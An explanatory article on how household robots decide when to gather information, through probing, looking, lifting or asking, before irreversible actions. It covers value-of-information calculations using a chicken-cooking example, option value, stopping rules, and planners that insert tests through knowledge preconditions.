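# Testing before acting: how household robots gather information before irreversible actions

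## What does it mean for a robot to test before it acts?

A household robot often can't see the facts it needs. It tests before it acts when it first does something to learn a missing fact, then takes the action that depends on it. Suppose a robot is cooking a chicken breast for dinner. Its camera shows that the surface has browned, but not whether the centre has become hot enough to be safe. The robot could serve the chicken now, or cook it for another five minutes, which makes raw meat less likely but dry meat more likely. Or it could test first by pushing a thermometer into the thickest part, and use the reading to decide whether to serve the chicken or keep cooking it.

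The doubt about the centre is an example of perceptual uncertainty, which is doubt about the state of the world that remains after the robot has used its current sensor readings. It matters more to a machine that acts than to one that only labels pictures. In *Revisiting Active Perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) imagine an image filter that recognises knives with 90 percent success. Nine correct pictures out of ten is a good result for a person searching a photo collection, but a robot that reaches for whatever the filter labels a knife will act on the wrong object one time in ten.

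Inserting the thermometer is an information-gathering action, or "test" for short, which is an action the robot takes at least partly to learn a fact it cannot yet perceive. Many ordinary chores serve partly as tests. In *I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026), a robot picks up a container and compares its measured mass with the mass expected of an empty one, so a single lift both moves the container and tests it. Cooking the chicken for five more minutes is not a test, because it makes the chicken more likely to be done but gives the robot no new reading. Engineers sometimes deliberately rely on actions that make a result more likely without measuring it. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) calls this sensorless manipulation and gives the example of a robot that tilts a tray until a part of unknown orientation slides into a known one. The tilting works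 without the robot ever learning how the part was originally lying.

Serving is different from both, because the robot cannot take it back once someone has eaten the chicken. An irreversible action is one whose effects the robot cannot undo with the other actions available to it. Taking the pan off the heat is reversible, since the robot can put it back. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the robot's abilities. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts removing a module from a live power unit as irreversible because it ruins a connector that the rover cannot repair, though a human crew could.

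### Looking, touching and asking

A robot can resolve a doubt by moving its camera, physically acting on the object, or asking a person. Moving the camera is usually the gentlest option because the robot touches nothing. Bajcsy and her colleagues describe a robot that is making a Greek salad and cannot find the knife because a bowl hides it. The robot may only need to step to one side to see the knife.

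A robot cannot learn some facts just by changing its viewpoint. Bohg and colleagues illustrate this with two Lego blocks fixed to a table. A robot that can only move its camera could circle them indefinitely without learning whether the upper block would come off the lower one. Bajcsy (1989) had already argued in *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* that vision alone cannot determine whether two objects are detachable, unless there is a visible gap between them or the robot has a great deal of prior knowledge about them.

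Interactive perception means learning about an object by physically acting on it, for example by pushing, lifting, shaking or probing it. Yuan and Holladay's robot pulls a drawer handle to check whether the drawer is locked, pushes a mug to check whether it will move, and draws a stroke on paper to check whether a pen has ink. A robot may also need to touch things to confirm its own work. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2020) gives the example of pulling on a door to make sure it is locked, and adds that physical interaction often yields a better estimate even when a camera can supply a rough one.

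The psychologist J. J. Gibson asked people to pick out a reference object from a set of irregular solid shapes. Bohg and colleagues report that subjects averaged 49 percent accuracy from a single image and 72 percent when they watched the shapes rotate, and reached 99 percent when they could hold and turn them. Human hands are far better sensors than most robot grippers, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a given robot would gain from touch.

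Robots often combine looking and touching. In *From Passive Execution to Active Exploration* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects, the robot opens a drawer with its arm, gathers information by looking again with its camera at the space it has uncovered, and only then decides whether to pick something up, close the drawer or search elsewhere.

By asking a person, a robot can learn facts that it cannot get by looking or touching. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, told MIT News that a robot cannot look around a kitchen and see what its owner would like for dinner. A planner can treat a question much like a measurement, and Huang and colleagues model a request for human approval as a sensing action with a cost and a deadline. For the chicken, the robot could call someone over to check, which works if somebody is at home and can judge the meat better than the thermometer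 can.

### How a planner represents what it does not know

To choose a test, a robot's software must represent what the robot doesn't know. It does this with a belief, which is a record of what may be true. A belief may hold probabilities. In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, for example, a robot's goal can be that a cup is in the cupboard with probability greater than 0.95. A coarser belief marks each fact as known true, known false or unknown. It must still keep unknown separate from false, because a drawer the robot has never tried and one it has found locked both lack the label "opens", but the robot should pull the first and make a different plan for the second.

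A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models a series of choices made when the true state is hidden and only noisy observations are available. For a robot handling a milk carton, the hidden state is how much milk is left. The robot can lift the carton, pour from it or fetch a new one. Lifting gives a slightly inaccurate force reading at the wrist, which the robot uses to update its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible amounts of milk. The model assigns a reward or penalty to each outcome, so lifting can be the best next action, even though it serves no milk, because it improves the choice that follows. Kroemer and colleagues consider the POMDP a more accurate description of most robot learning problems than the usual model with a visible state, but they wrote in 2020 that it was uncommon in that field because it is computationally hard to solve.

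Planners also work with preconditions, which are facts that must hold before a planner may use an action. For example, the robot may put a mug in a drawer only if the drawer opens. If the robot's belief does not include whether the drawer opens, the planner cannot yet use that action, so it is useful for the robot to pull the handle first.

The robot must also work out how its arm will carry out these steps. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, points out that a symbolic plan can put picking before placing without specifying how the robot does either. Task and motion planning (TAMP) is the joint search for a sequence of actions and for the grasps, poses and paths that carry them out. In *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that must put a pot on a stove burner. If a kettle is already there, the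 pot won't fit, and the robot must add a step to move the kettle first. Tests have the same geometric constraints. To probe the chicken, the robot needs a free hand, a thermometer within reach and a clear path into the pan.

A plan can easily leave out uncertainty, as the textbook "cook" action in the same survey shows. Its precondition is that the food is on the stove, and its effect is that the food is cooked. For most of the survey, Garrett and colleagues assume that the robot has complete knowledge of the world and that actions always have their stated effects. These simplifications are reasonable for studying geometry, but a planner built this way would list the chicken as cooked as soon as the "cook" step had run, and would not include a step to check it with a thermometer. Garrett and colleagues treat uncertainty about the present state as an extension, and name belief-space planning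 as the remedy, in which the robot plans over what it will know as well as what the world will be like.

### Origins of the idea

The idea is older than household robots. In 1971 the researchers Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone suggested that a vision system might walk round an object to resolve ambiguities, and that prodding the object would be even more rewarding. They offered no method, and according to Ruzena Bajcsy and colleagues the suggestion faded from the field. Bajcsy revived it in papers of 1985 and 1988 under the name active perception. She proposed treating data gathering as a control problem, in which the robot's current interpretation of a scene determines what it measures next. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote in a 1989 report. The report also extended the idea beyond cameras, describing a robot that takes apart a heap of objects thrown at random on a flat surface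 by pushing, pulling, shaking and lifting until the scene is simple enough to interpret.

Work of the second kind grew into its own field, which Bohg and colleagues defined in a 2016 survey. They use "interactive perception" for approaches that use any kind of forceful interaction with the environment to make perception easier. Most researchers in active perception had changed only the camera's settings or position. Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan (2026) still make this distinction in *Zero-shot Interactive Perception*, separating robots that shift their viewpoint from robots that move the obstacle.

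Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez brought this kind of sensing into a planner for household tasks in 2013. Kaelbling gave MIT News the example of a robot about to take a box of cereal from a shelf. If the robot is too uncertain about the box's position to grasp it, it first takes a closer look. In the paper, a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, had to move a soda box with a soup can in the way. The planner scheduled four looks at the can but stopped after two, because by then the can's position was certain enough. In a simulated example from the same paper, the robot must move only one of two cups on a table, and it doesn't locate the other precisely. Bajcsy and colleagues describe this selectiveness when they say that an active perceiver "knows why it wishes to sense". The robot was slow, however, taking about seven minutes on average to complete the soda-box task, with roughly half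 of that spent on planning.

### The safety claim

This early work aimed mainly to complete tasks, such as getting the cup into the cupboard, rather than to prevent harm. The case for testing as a safety measure is harder to make, because a test prevents harm only if the robot recognizes that it is uncertain, the test is informative, the result changes what the robot does, and the test does less harm than it prevents.

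Before a robot can test, it must recognize that it lacks information. In Sripada and colleagues' system, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, checks whether the current picture answers a question such as what lies under an eraser. The robot acts to find out more only if the model classifies the picture as insufficient. If the model wrongly classifies the first picture as sufficient, the robot runs no test, however good it is at pushing and lifting. A robot that takes browned skin as proof that chicken is cooked makes the same mistake.

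Whether a test is informative depends on what the robot knows about its own action. Bohg and colleagues describe a robot that has to estimate the weight of a ball. If it watches a person push the ball, it cannot estimate the weight with any confidence because it does not know how hard the person pushed. If it pushes the ball itself with a known force, it can work out the weight from how far the ball rolls. Similarly, a thermometer reading from the thin end of a piece of meat is weak evidence of the temperature at the thick end. Yuan and Holladay assume that every test is conclusive. On their real robot, if the contact force passes 10 newtons and the object has not shifted, the robot records it as immovable. It would therefore record a heavy casserole dish that slides at 15 newtons as immovable, just as it would a shelf screwed to the wall.

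Even an accurate reading is useless if the robot would do the same thing whatever the result, such as serve dinner at seven o'clock. In Yuan and Holladay's tasks, the results change the plan. If a mug is not empty, the robot pours it out before putting it away, and if a drawer is locked, it leaves the object on the table. While preparing to pick up the soup can, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's robot saw that the soda box was not quite where its plan had placed it, so it abandoned that part of the plan and made a new one.

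The last condition concerns the test's side effects. A push that shows a mug is movable also shifts it by an uncertain distance, and Yuan and Holladay found that this could put the mug in the way of arm movements the robot had already planned. In their experiments, the robot had to do some replanning. In a kitchen, a push could break the mug, or a thermometer could carry bacteria from undercooked chicken into the salad. Some tests are also irreversible. A robot that cuts open a chicken breast to check its colour can no longer serve it whole.

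## When is a test worth its cost?

Every test takes at least some time, and a robot that checked everything would finish its tasks late. A test is worth doing if it improves the decision that follows enough to justify the time and other resources it uses. Decision analysts call the expected improvement the value of information. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

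To calculate it, the planner first finds the expected loss of each action the robot could take now, which is the loss in each possible case weighted by the probability of that case, and keeps the smallest. It then does the same for each result the test could give, using the belief the robot would hold after that result, and averages the answers according to how likely each result is. The value of information is the difference:

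value of information = (expected loss of the best choice now) − (average expected loss of the best choice after each possible result)

The formula leaves out the cost of the test itself, so the robot should test only if the value of information is greater than that cost. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) describes medical expert systems that use this rule to recommend tests. Value and cost must be in the same units. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses pounds for both in its example of a legal search, where reading one document costs £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one avoids £200 of litigation.

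A robot can judge whether a test is worthwhile only as accurately as it can estimate what the test will reveal. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Visual Perception* that a calculation may rate a camera position as informative even when the robot cannot reach it.

### The chicken in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a robot loses 500 points for serving undercooked chicken. Cooking the chicken for ten more minutes always fixes the problem, but carries a penalty of 60 points for delay and dryness. Using the probe carries a penalty of 20 points. The probe flags 95 percent of undercooked pieces, but also 10 percent of cooked ones.

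If the robot estimates a 10 percent chance that the chicken is undercooked, serving it now has an expected loss of 0.10 × 500 = 50. Cooking it longer has a loss of 60, so without a test, the robot should serve it now.

With the probe, the robot will see a flag 18.5 percent of the time: 9.5 percent from undercooked pieces and 9 percent from false alarms. A flag raises the chance of undercooking to about 51 percent, so the robot should keep cooking, which carries a loss of 60. In the other 81.5 percent of cases, the probe raises no flag, the chance of undercooking falls to about 0.6 percent, and the robot should serve. The average loss is 0.185 × 60 = 11.1 from extra cooking plus 0.005 × 500 = 2.5 from undercooked pieces that the probe missed, or 13.6 in total. The value of information is therefore 50 − 13.6 = 36.4. Using the probe carries a loss of 20, so the robot is 16.4 better off overall.

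### The range in which testing pays

The answer depends on how worried the robot was to begin with. Let p be the chance that the chicken is undercooked. Serving now has an expected loss of 500p, and more cooking costs 60 whatever p is. A robot that probes and follows the reading pays 20 for the probe, 60 whenever it sees a flag, and 500 whenever the probe misses an undercooked piece:

20 + 60 × (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)) + 500 × 0.05p = 26 + 76p

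The expected cost of probing is less than that of serving immediately (500p) when p is above 26/424, or about 6 percent. It is less than that of cooking longer (60) when p is below 34/76, or about 45 percent. The robot should therefore probe when p is between 6 and 45 percent, serve without probing when p is lower, and keep cooking without probing when p is higher.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two such thresholds for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. It recommended testing only when the probability of disease lies between them.

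When the chance of undercooking is 1 percent, the probe's result cannot change what the robot does. The robot should cook instead of serving when that chance passes a threshold. Heckerman and colleagues write the threshold as C/(C + B), where C is the loss from acting when there was no need and B is the benefit of acting when there was. The loss from needless cooking is 60, and cooking an undercooked piece saves 500 − 60 = 440, so the threshold is 60/500, or 12 percent. A flag raises a 1 percent chance to only about 9 percent, so the robot should serve with or without a flag, and the probe is worth nothing.

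The test also can't change the decision when the chance of undercooking is above about 71 percent. Even a clear reading would leave that chance over 12 percent, so the robot should cook regardless. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a similar case among patients with HIV in Uganda. Some were already so likely to have tuberculosis that a negative rapid test would not have brought the probability below the level at which doctors treat. The paper concludes that such patients do not need the test.

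Testing can even increase a robot's expected loss if the robot reacts badly to the results. If it starts at 1 percent and keeps cooking every time it sees a flag, its expected loss rises from 5 to about 6.8, not counting the probe itself. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019), a study of inspecting and maintaining structures, proves that information never has a negative expected value for a decision-maker who follows the best possible policy, and shows that it can under a worse policy.

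If serving undercooked chicken instead costs 5,000, perhaps because someone in the house has a weak immune system, the cost of probing and following the reading becomes 26 + 301p. Testing is then worthwhile over a lower range of p, from about 0.6 to 11 percent.

| Chance undercooked | Harm if served undercooked | Serve now | Keep cooking | Probe and follow the reading | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
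| 1% | 500 | 5 | 60 | 26.8 | Serve |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 60 | 33.6 | Probe |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 60 | 48.8 | Probe |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 60 | 64 | Keep cooking |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 60 | 29 | Probe |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 60 | 56.1 | Probe |
| 30% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 60 | 116.3 | Keep cooking |

Greater harm makes the robot start testing at a much lower level of doubt, but also stop relying on the test at a lower level. At 30 percent doubt, the probe would miss an undercooked piece 1.5 percent of the time. With a penalty of 5,000 points per miss, the expected penalty from misses alone is 75 points, which is more than the penalty for ten more minutes of cooking, so the robot should keep cooking. This depends on the robot having an alternative that always works and carries a small penalty. Where it has none, greater harm strengthens the case for testing or calling a person.

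The calculation also assumes that the probe can only flag a piece as undercooked or not, but a thermometer gives a temperature, and the robot can choose the cutoff. Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that fixing a test's error rates in advance makes the testing range too narrow when the test gives a continuous reading. Suppose a stricter cutoff would flag 99 percent of undercooked pieces and 30 percent of cooked ones. At a harm of 5,000, the highest chance of undercooking at which probing is better than cooking longer would then rise from 11 to 24 percent.

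### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Economists reached a similar result for irreversible decisions about land in 1974, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and, independently, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

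Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone, and will learn at the start of the second period how much the land is worth in each state. If the planner develops now, the land stays developed whatever the news. If the planner waits, the second decision can follow the news. Waiting is therefore worth the average of the better option in each case, and a planner who ignores the coming news counts only the better of the two averages. In symbols, with K for the later benefit of keeping the land and D for that of developing it, the difference is:

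option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

E means the average over the possible news. The difference is never negative, because choosing after the news can always do at least as well as making the same choice every time. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the averages anyway.

A household robot faces the same choice over a letter that is probably junk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that shredding the letter gains 10 points if it is junk and loses 90 if the owner needs it, and that the robot estimates an 8 percent chance that the owner does. Shredding it now has an average gain of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2, which is better than the 0 points for leaving it on the desk permanently. But if the owner will be home this evening and can say whether the letter matters, the robot can wait and shred it only if it is junk, for an average gain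 of 0.92 × 10 = 9.2. The option value is the difference, 7.2, so the robot should wait unless leaving the letter out for the afternoon loses more than 7.2 points. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for firms, which should commit to a project only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information they expect to gain by waiting.

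If the robot could print a perfect copy of the letter for free, it could shred the original now and correct any mistake in the evening. Irreversibility matters because the answer is useless once the robot has acted. A planner need not add a bonus for caution to the value of information, because Fisher shows that option value already is a value of information, conditional on the choice still being open. A planner already includes option value if it compares "test, then decide" with "act now" and counts the full loss from irreversible mistakes.

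The argument for waiting fails when the delay itself does harm. A robot that sees oil starting to smoke should take the pan off the heat before it looks for a thermometer. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a steak overcooks while the robot searches the drawers, it can't be made rare again.

Waiting is also pointless if the robot will learn nothing from it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to learn more, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, as a requirement for waiting to be worthwhile. If the owner is away for a month and the robot cannot call, leaving the letter on the desk until the evening gains nothing. Sometimes the irreversible act is the only source of information. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the case for holding back can then disappear.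 Similarly, a robot may have to open a sealed jar of jam to find out whether the jam has gone off, as the jar will look the same tomorrow if left sealed.

The original result also applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions need modifying when development can be partial. A robot deciding how much salt to add faces a similar choice of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized. The effect fails, for example, when the decision-maker is very unwilling to give up present benefits for later ones.

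### Prices and budgets

So far, the robot has subtracted a penalty for the probe from what it gains. Krause and Guestrin distinguish this kind of penalty from a budget, which limits the total spent on observations but takes nothing off the reward within that limit. Their example is a solar-powered sensor that regains a certain amount of energy each day. Because the sensor can replace that energy tomorrow, using it today carries effectively no penalty until the energy runs out.

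A budget for tests and a penalty on each test can lead the robot to different choices. Suppose guests arrive in five minutes and the robot has time for only one test. If the probe fits within that time and has no other downside, it is worth using on the chicken whenever the result could change the decision, which is anywhere from about 1.4 to 71 percent instead of 6 to 45. But the robot might also want to check that it has turned off the iron. If the probe is worth 36.4 and checking the iron is worth 50, the robot should check the iron and decide about the chicken without a reading. With a penalty of 20 on each test and no time limit, it would do both. A budget makes sense for things that run out, such as battery charge or the minutes before dinner. A designer who uses one only to keep the robot from testing too often may rule out a worthwhile test.

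A test's cost may also depend on what the robot is trying to find out. Krause and Guestrin note that a diagnostic test can carry different risks depending on which illness the patient has. Lifting a mug to check whether it is empty is harmless if it is, but may spill coffee if it isn't, so the robot also has to average the cost over its belief about the mug. Tests can also fail to produce a reading. *NeuronSifter* (2026), a system that chooses measurements for comparing brain treatments, subtracts the expected cost of a measurement and a penalty for the chance that it fails.

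### Tests that are only useful together

The simplest planners evaluate each test as if it were the last one before acting. Heckerman and colleagues call this a myopic analysis and warn that it can end testing too early, because a pair of tests may be worth running even when neither test is worth running alone.

In a small example from Krause and Guestrin, a system is asked to label something as one of two equally likely types. It gains 1 for a correct label, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it declines to answer. Each of two independent observations is right three times out of four. After one observation, answering has an expected gain of 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0, the same as declining, so a single observation is worth nothing. With two, the system can answer when they agree and decline otherwise. Both are right 9/16 of the time and both are wrong 1/16 of the time, so the expected gain is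 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 6/16.

This can happen with the chicken. In the earlier case, with a harm of 500 and a 1 percent chance of undercooking, one flag was not enough to change the decision. A robot that looks only one test ahead will therefore serve at once, even if the probe costs only 2. But two flags in a row would raise the chance of undercooking to about 48 percent, which is enough to justify more cooking. A plan to probe once, and again only after a flag, is worth about 3.4 and costs about 2.2 on average, so it is worthwhile. This assumes that the two readings make independent errors, but two readings from the same thin end of the breast are likely to be wrong together.

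Very noisy sensors cause the same problem. In an example from *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009), a system chooses between an item of known value and one that is probably worse but might be better. One noisy measurement of the uncertain item would improve the choice too little to justify taking it, so a one-step planner takes none, even though several in a row would be worthwhile. Each measurement up to the third adds more benefit than the one before.

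Considering every sequence of tests would solve this, but their number grows exponentially with the number of tests. Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise for when no single test is worthwhile. The planner ranks the tests by net value, then checks whether the top two are worthwhile together, then the top three, and so on. This finds some useful groups, but not all of them. How much worse a one-step planner does in practice varies. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. A kitchen robot with two or three tests can probably compare all the short sequences.

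### When to stop

After each result, the robot updates its belief and decides again whether to act or run another test. Krause and Guestrin write the ideal rule as a recursion in which the robot picks the better of two options. It can act now, or it can run the best next test and then apply the same rule with what it has learned. The planner works backwards from the point where the budget has run out.

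Some cases need much less calculation. No test can be worth more than perfect information, so *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* points out that stopping is certainly right when perfect information would be worth no more than the next observation costs. After a clear reading on the chicken that began at 10 percent, perfect information is worth only about 2.7 points, far below the 20 that another probe would cost, so the robot should serve it. After a flag, perfect information is worth about 29 points, so this shortcut doesn't settle the matter. But a second independent reading from the same imperfect probe is worth only about 15, and allowing for more readings after that doesn't change the answer, so the robot should stop probing and keep cooking.

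*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds safety limits to a recursion of this kind, for software agents that must decide whether to trust a stored memory. Each check adds to the agent's loss and also uses up part of a budget. The agent may act only if its expected loss is low enough and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and the probability of serious harm is below a set limit. With a limit of 1 percent, the robot in the first chicken example could not serve at a 10 percent chance of undercooking, even though serving had a lower expected loss than more cooking. It could serve after a clear reading, which lowers the chance to 0.6 percent. The paper uses the full recursion as a standard for evaluation, but the deployed agent does not run it.

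Systems can also test too much. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares an AI agent before and after training on a task where the agent pays to inspect options and then picks one. Both versions found the same leading option, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The untrained version went on to inspect all 14 options at a cost of 134, for a net loss of 40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and made the same choice for a net gain of 66.29. It had reasoned that another inspection would be worthwhile only if it revealed a dramatically better option, which seemed unlikely.

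## How does a planner come to include a test?

Many household planners lack the probabilities, losses and error rates needed to calculate the value of information. They include a test when the robot needs to take an action whose precondition it doesn't yet know to be true. For example, if the robot may throw away only cups that it knows to be empty, and can find out only by looking inside, then every workable plan for throwing away an uninspected cup includes looking inside it first.

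### Recording what the robot knows

An ordinary planner treats any fact missing from its list of true facts as false, so it cannot mark a fact as unknown. *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) replaces each fact with two facts about what the robot knows. The first holds when the robot knows the original fact is true, and the second holds when the robot knows it is false. If neither holds, the original fact is unknown. Each new fact is either true or false, so standard planning software can work with it.

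Two recent robot systems use versions of this. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses one marker for "known true" and another for "known false". For whether a cup is empty, these are KEmpty+ and KEmpty−. Yuan and Holladay use CheckedX to record that the robot has tested for a property X, and IsX to record that the object turned out to have it.

| What the robot knows about a cup | Zhao and colleagues | Yuan and Holladay |
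|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | Neither marker | Neither marker |
| Found to be empty | KEmpty+ | CheckedEmpty and IsEmpty |
| Found not to be empty | KEmpty− | CheckedEmpty only |

The two schemes hold the same information, and neither records how likely each possibility is. Both mark a cup as unknown whether it is almost certainly empty or equally likely to be full or empty.

### From a precondition to a look or a lift

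Suppose the goal is to have a blue cup in the bin, and a designer has given the "throw away" action the precondition that the cup is known to be empty. The plan is easiest to follow backwards from the goal:

1. To throw the cup away, the robot must be holding it and must know that it is empty.
2. The only action that can make the cup "known empty" is a look inside. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a look requires the cup to be standing on a surface, the robot's hand to be empty, the camera on its arm to be above the cup, and the contents to be unknown.
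3. The camera is not above the cup yet, so the planner adds an arm movement, which in turn requires that nothing blocks the cup.

In the order the robot carries it out, the plan is to move the camera over the cup, look inside, pick the cup up and throw it away. Nobody had to write a rule that the robot should look into cups first. The order also comes from the preconditions, because the robot's hand must be empty when it looks, so it has to look before picking the cup up. If the cup had a lid, the planner would have to add steps to take the lid off and put it down. Looking also requires the contents to be unknown, so the robot doesn't inspect the same cup twice.

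A planner can include a lift as a test in the same way. In Gaschler, Petrick and colleagues' *Robot Task Planning with Contingencies for Run-time Sensing* (2013), a robot arm moves drinks containers from one table to another. It can carry a container upright if it knows that the drink could spill, or in any position if it knows that the drink couldn't. It finds out by weighing the container, which it can do only after grasping it. The planner therefore has the arm grasp and weigh each container before choosing how to carry it. A person might skip the weighing and carry everything upright, which is safe either way. This robot can't, because even the upright action requires it to know first that the drink could spill.

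A goal can also require knowledge. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the robot must clear out a drawer, and the goal includes knowing that the drawer is empty, so the robot has to open it and look even if there turns out to be nothing to remove.

### Assuming the hoped-for result

Looking into a cup can show that it is empty or that it is full, but standard planning software requires each action to have only one result. The usual workaround is to split the look into two imaginary actions, one for each result, and let the planner use whichever helps. If the goal is to put the cup in the bin, the planner uses the look that finds it empty. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the unhelpful version. The planner in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026)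 similarly assumes that a dish the robot hasn't found yet will be clean, and replans if it is dirty.

The assumption affects only the plan. The robot still looks into the cup and updates its belief with what it finds. If there is coffee inside, the cup is now "known not empty" and the robot can't use "throw away" on it. The planner starts again from the new belief and may add a step to pour the coffee out. If no sequence of actions can reach the goal, Zhao and colleagues' system reports that the goal is infeasible. SDR, an earlier planner from Brafman and Shani (2014), similarly executes a plan for as long as this is safe and then replans.

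This cycle can't go on forever in the problems Bonet and Geffner study, because with each new plan the robot either reaches its goal or learns a new fact. The number of facts is finite, and a known fact stays known. The two researchers prove that the robot will reach its goal under certain conditions, including that it can always get from any situation to any other. Their planner solved 462 of 545 test puzzles, most of them set on grids. In one puzzle, 18 balls of four possible colours were hidden on a grid of 81 squares, which allows more than 10^45 starting arrangements.

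An irreversible action violates the condition that the robot can get from any situation to any other. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that optimism is "not always good", in particular when the agent cannot back up. The danger is that the robot may take an irreversible action before the test. Suppose a robot has to replace an old carton of milk with a fresh one, and its planner assumes that there is fresh milk in the fridge. The robot could pour the old milk away before or after opening the fridge. The planner treats the two orders as equivalent because, on its assumption, both end with fresh milk on the table. If the fridge is empty, pouring the old milk away first leaves the household with no milk.

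Xiao and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a large penalty to any action that involves an object the robot has an unverified guess about. This makes the planner more likely to put the test early in the plan. But it would not save the old milk, because pouring it away involves only the old carton, and the guess is about the new one.

### Planning for every result in advance

A planner can avoid the optimistic assumption by working out, before the robot moves, what to do after each possible result. The plan is a tree that splits at every test. Gaschler and colleagues' robot uses a plan like this for its drinks. After the robot weighs the first can, the plan splits into one branch for carrying it upright and another for carrying it freely, and each branch splits again at the second can. Two cans give four possible sequences, and ten cans would give 1,024.

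*Hybrid Conditional Planning using Answer Set Programming* (Yalciner, Nouman and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a two-armed mobile robot that lays a kitchen table for lunch. The robot doesn't know what the diner wants to eat, where some of the dishes and cutlery are, or whether they are clean. To find out, it asks the diner about the food, searches for a missing object, and inspects a plate for dirt, which it can do only while holding the plate. It can wash dirty items at the tap.

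The planner first finds a complete plan for one set of check results. It then returns to each check in that plan, assumes a different result, and plans from there, until every result of every check leads to a properly laid table. It works on many of these branches in parallel and reuses a branch when two different histories lead to the same situation. It also tests whether the robot can physically carry out each step. In an example with two robots, every branch was executable when the planner included these geometric tests, and none was when it left them out.

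The trees that branching planners build grow quickly. The smallest of 12 table-laying problems needed a tree with 3 checks and 114 actions in all, which took 19 seconds to compute. The tenth needed 224 checks and 1,844 actions, and took 202 seconds. The robot would follow only one path through that tree, at most 31 actions long, so most of the planning would be for situations that never arise. On a standard puzzle with hidden coloured balls, one tree reached 4.7 million actions and took more than three and a half hours. Bonet and Geffner didn't compare their replanner with branching planners on their own puzzles, because the full trees would have been too large.

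A branching planner can find dead ends before the robot reaches them. In the milk example, pouring first leaves one branch without any milk, so the planner would have the robot check the fridge before pouring. Yalciner and colleagues note that planners which sense as they go sometimes fail to reach the goal because they leave out many contingencies. A household robot could perhaps combine the two methods by branching on the few results that matter to an irreversible action and replanning for everything else.

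Yalciner and colleagues' planner also favors plans with fewer checks, but only among those with the fewest other actions. In the ninth problem, its tree had 58 checks, while an older planner's had 103. This is a very rough way to weigh checks, since interrupting the diner counts the same as glancing at a fork.

### Letting a vision-language model judge the facts

All these planners need a way to turn a camera image into a label such as "empty" or "not empty". For a long time, engineers built a separate detector for each property. Zhao and colleagues instead use one general vision-language model, GPT-4o, for all the properties. A person gives the robot an instruction such as "move all empty cups into the bin", and a language model translates it into a logical goal. Other models find the objects in the camera images and locate them in the room. GPT-4o then answers a set of written questions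 about the images, and the system uses the answers to mark each fact as known true, known false or unknown. A standard planner produces a plan, and the robot carries out the first step. The system then updates its belief and replans if the result differs from what it assumed.

The wording of the questions sets the standard of evidence. Under its instructions, GPT-4o should answer that a container is empty if, for example, only one colour is visible inside. A mug filled to the brim with black coffee might also meet that test and be wrongly judged empty.

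Zhao and colleagues compared the system with four alternatives on three tasks, running each method ten times per task. The tasks took place in a simulated environment made of real photographs, where each action led to a new photograph, so the results don't depend on how well a robot can grip or walk. The first task was to move cups into a box, with nothing important hidden. The second was to open a drawer and remove whatever was inside. The third was to find sealed boxes, weigh them on a scale and throw away the empty ones, which took at least 14 steps.

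| Method | Moving cups | Cleaning a drawer | Sorting boxes by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o plans directly from images | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o describes the scene, then a language model plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o labels facts as true or false, then a language model plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
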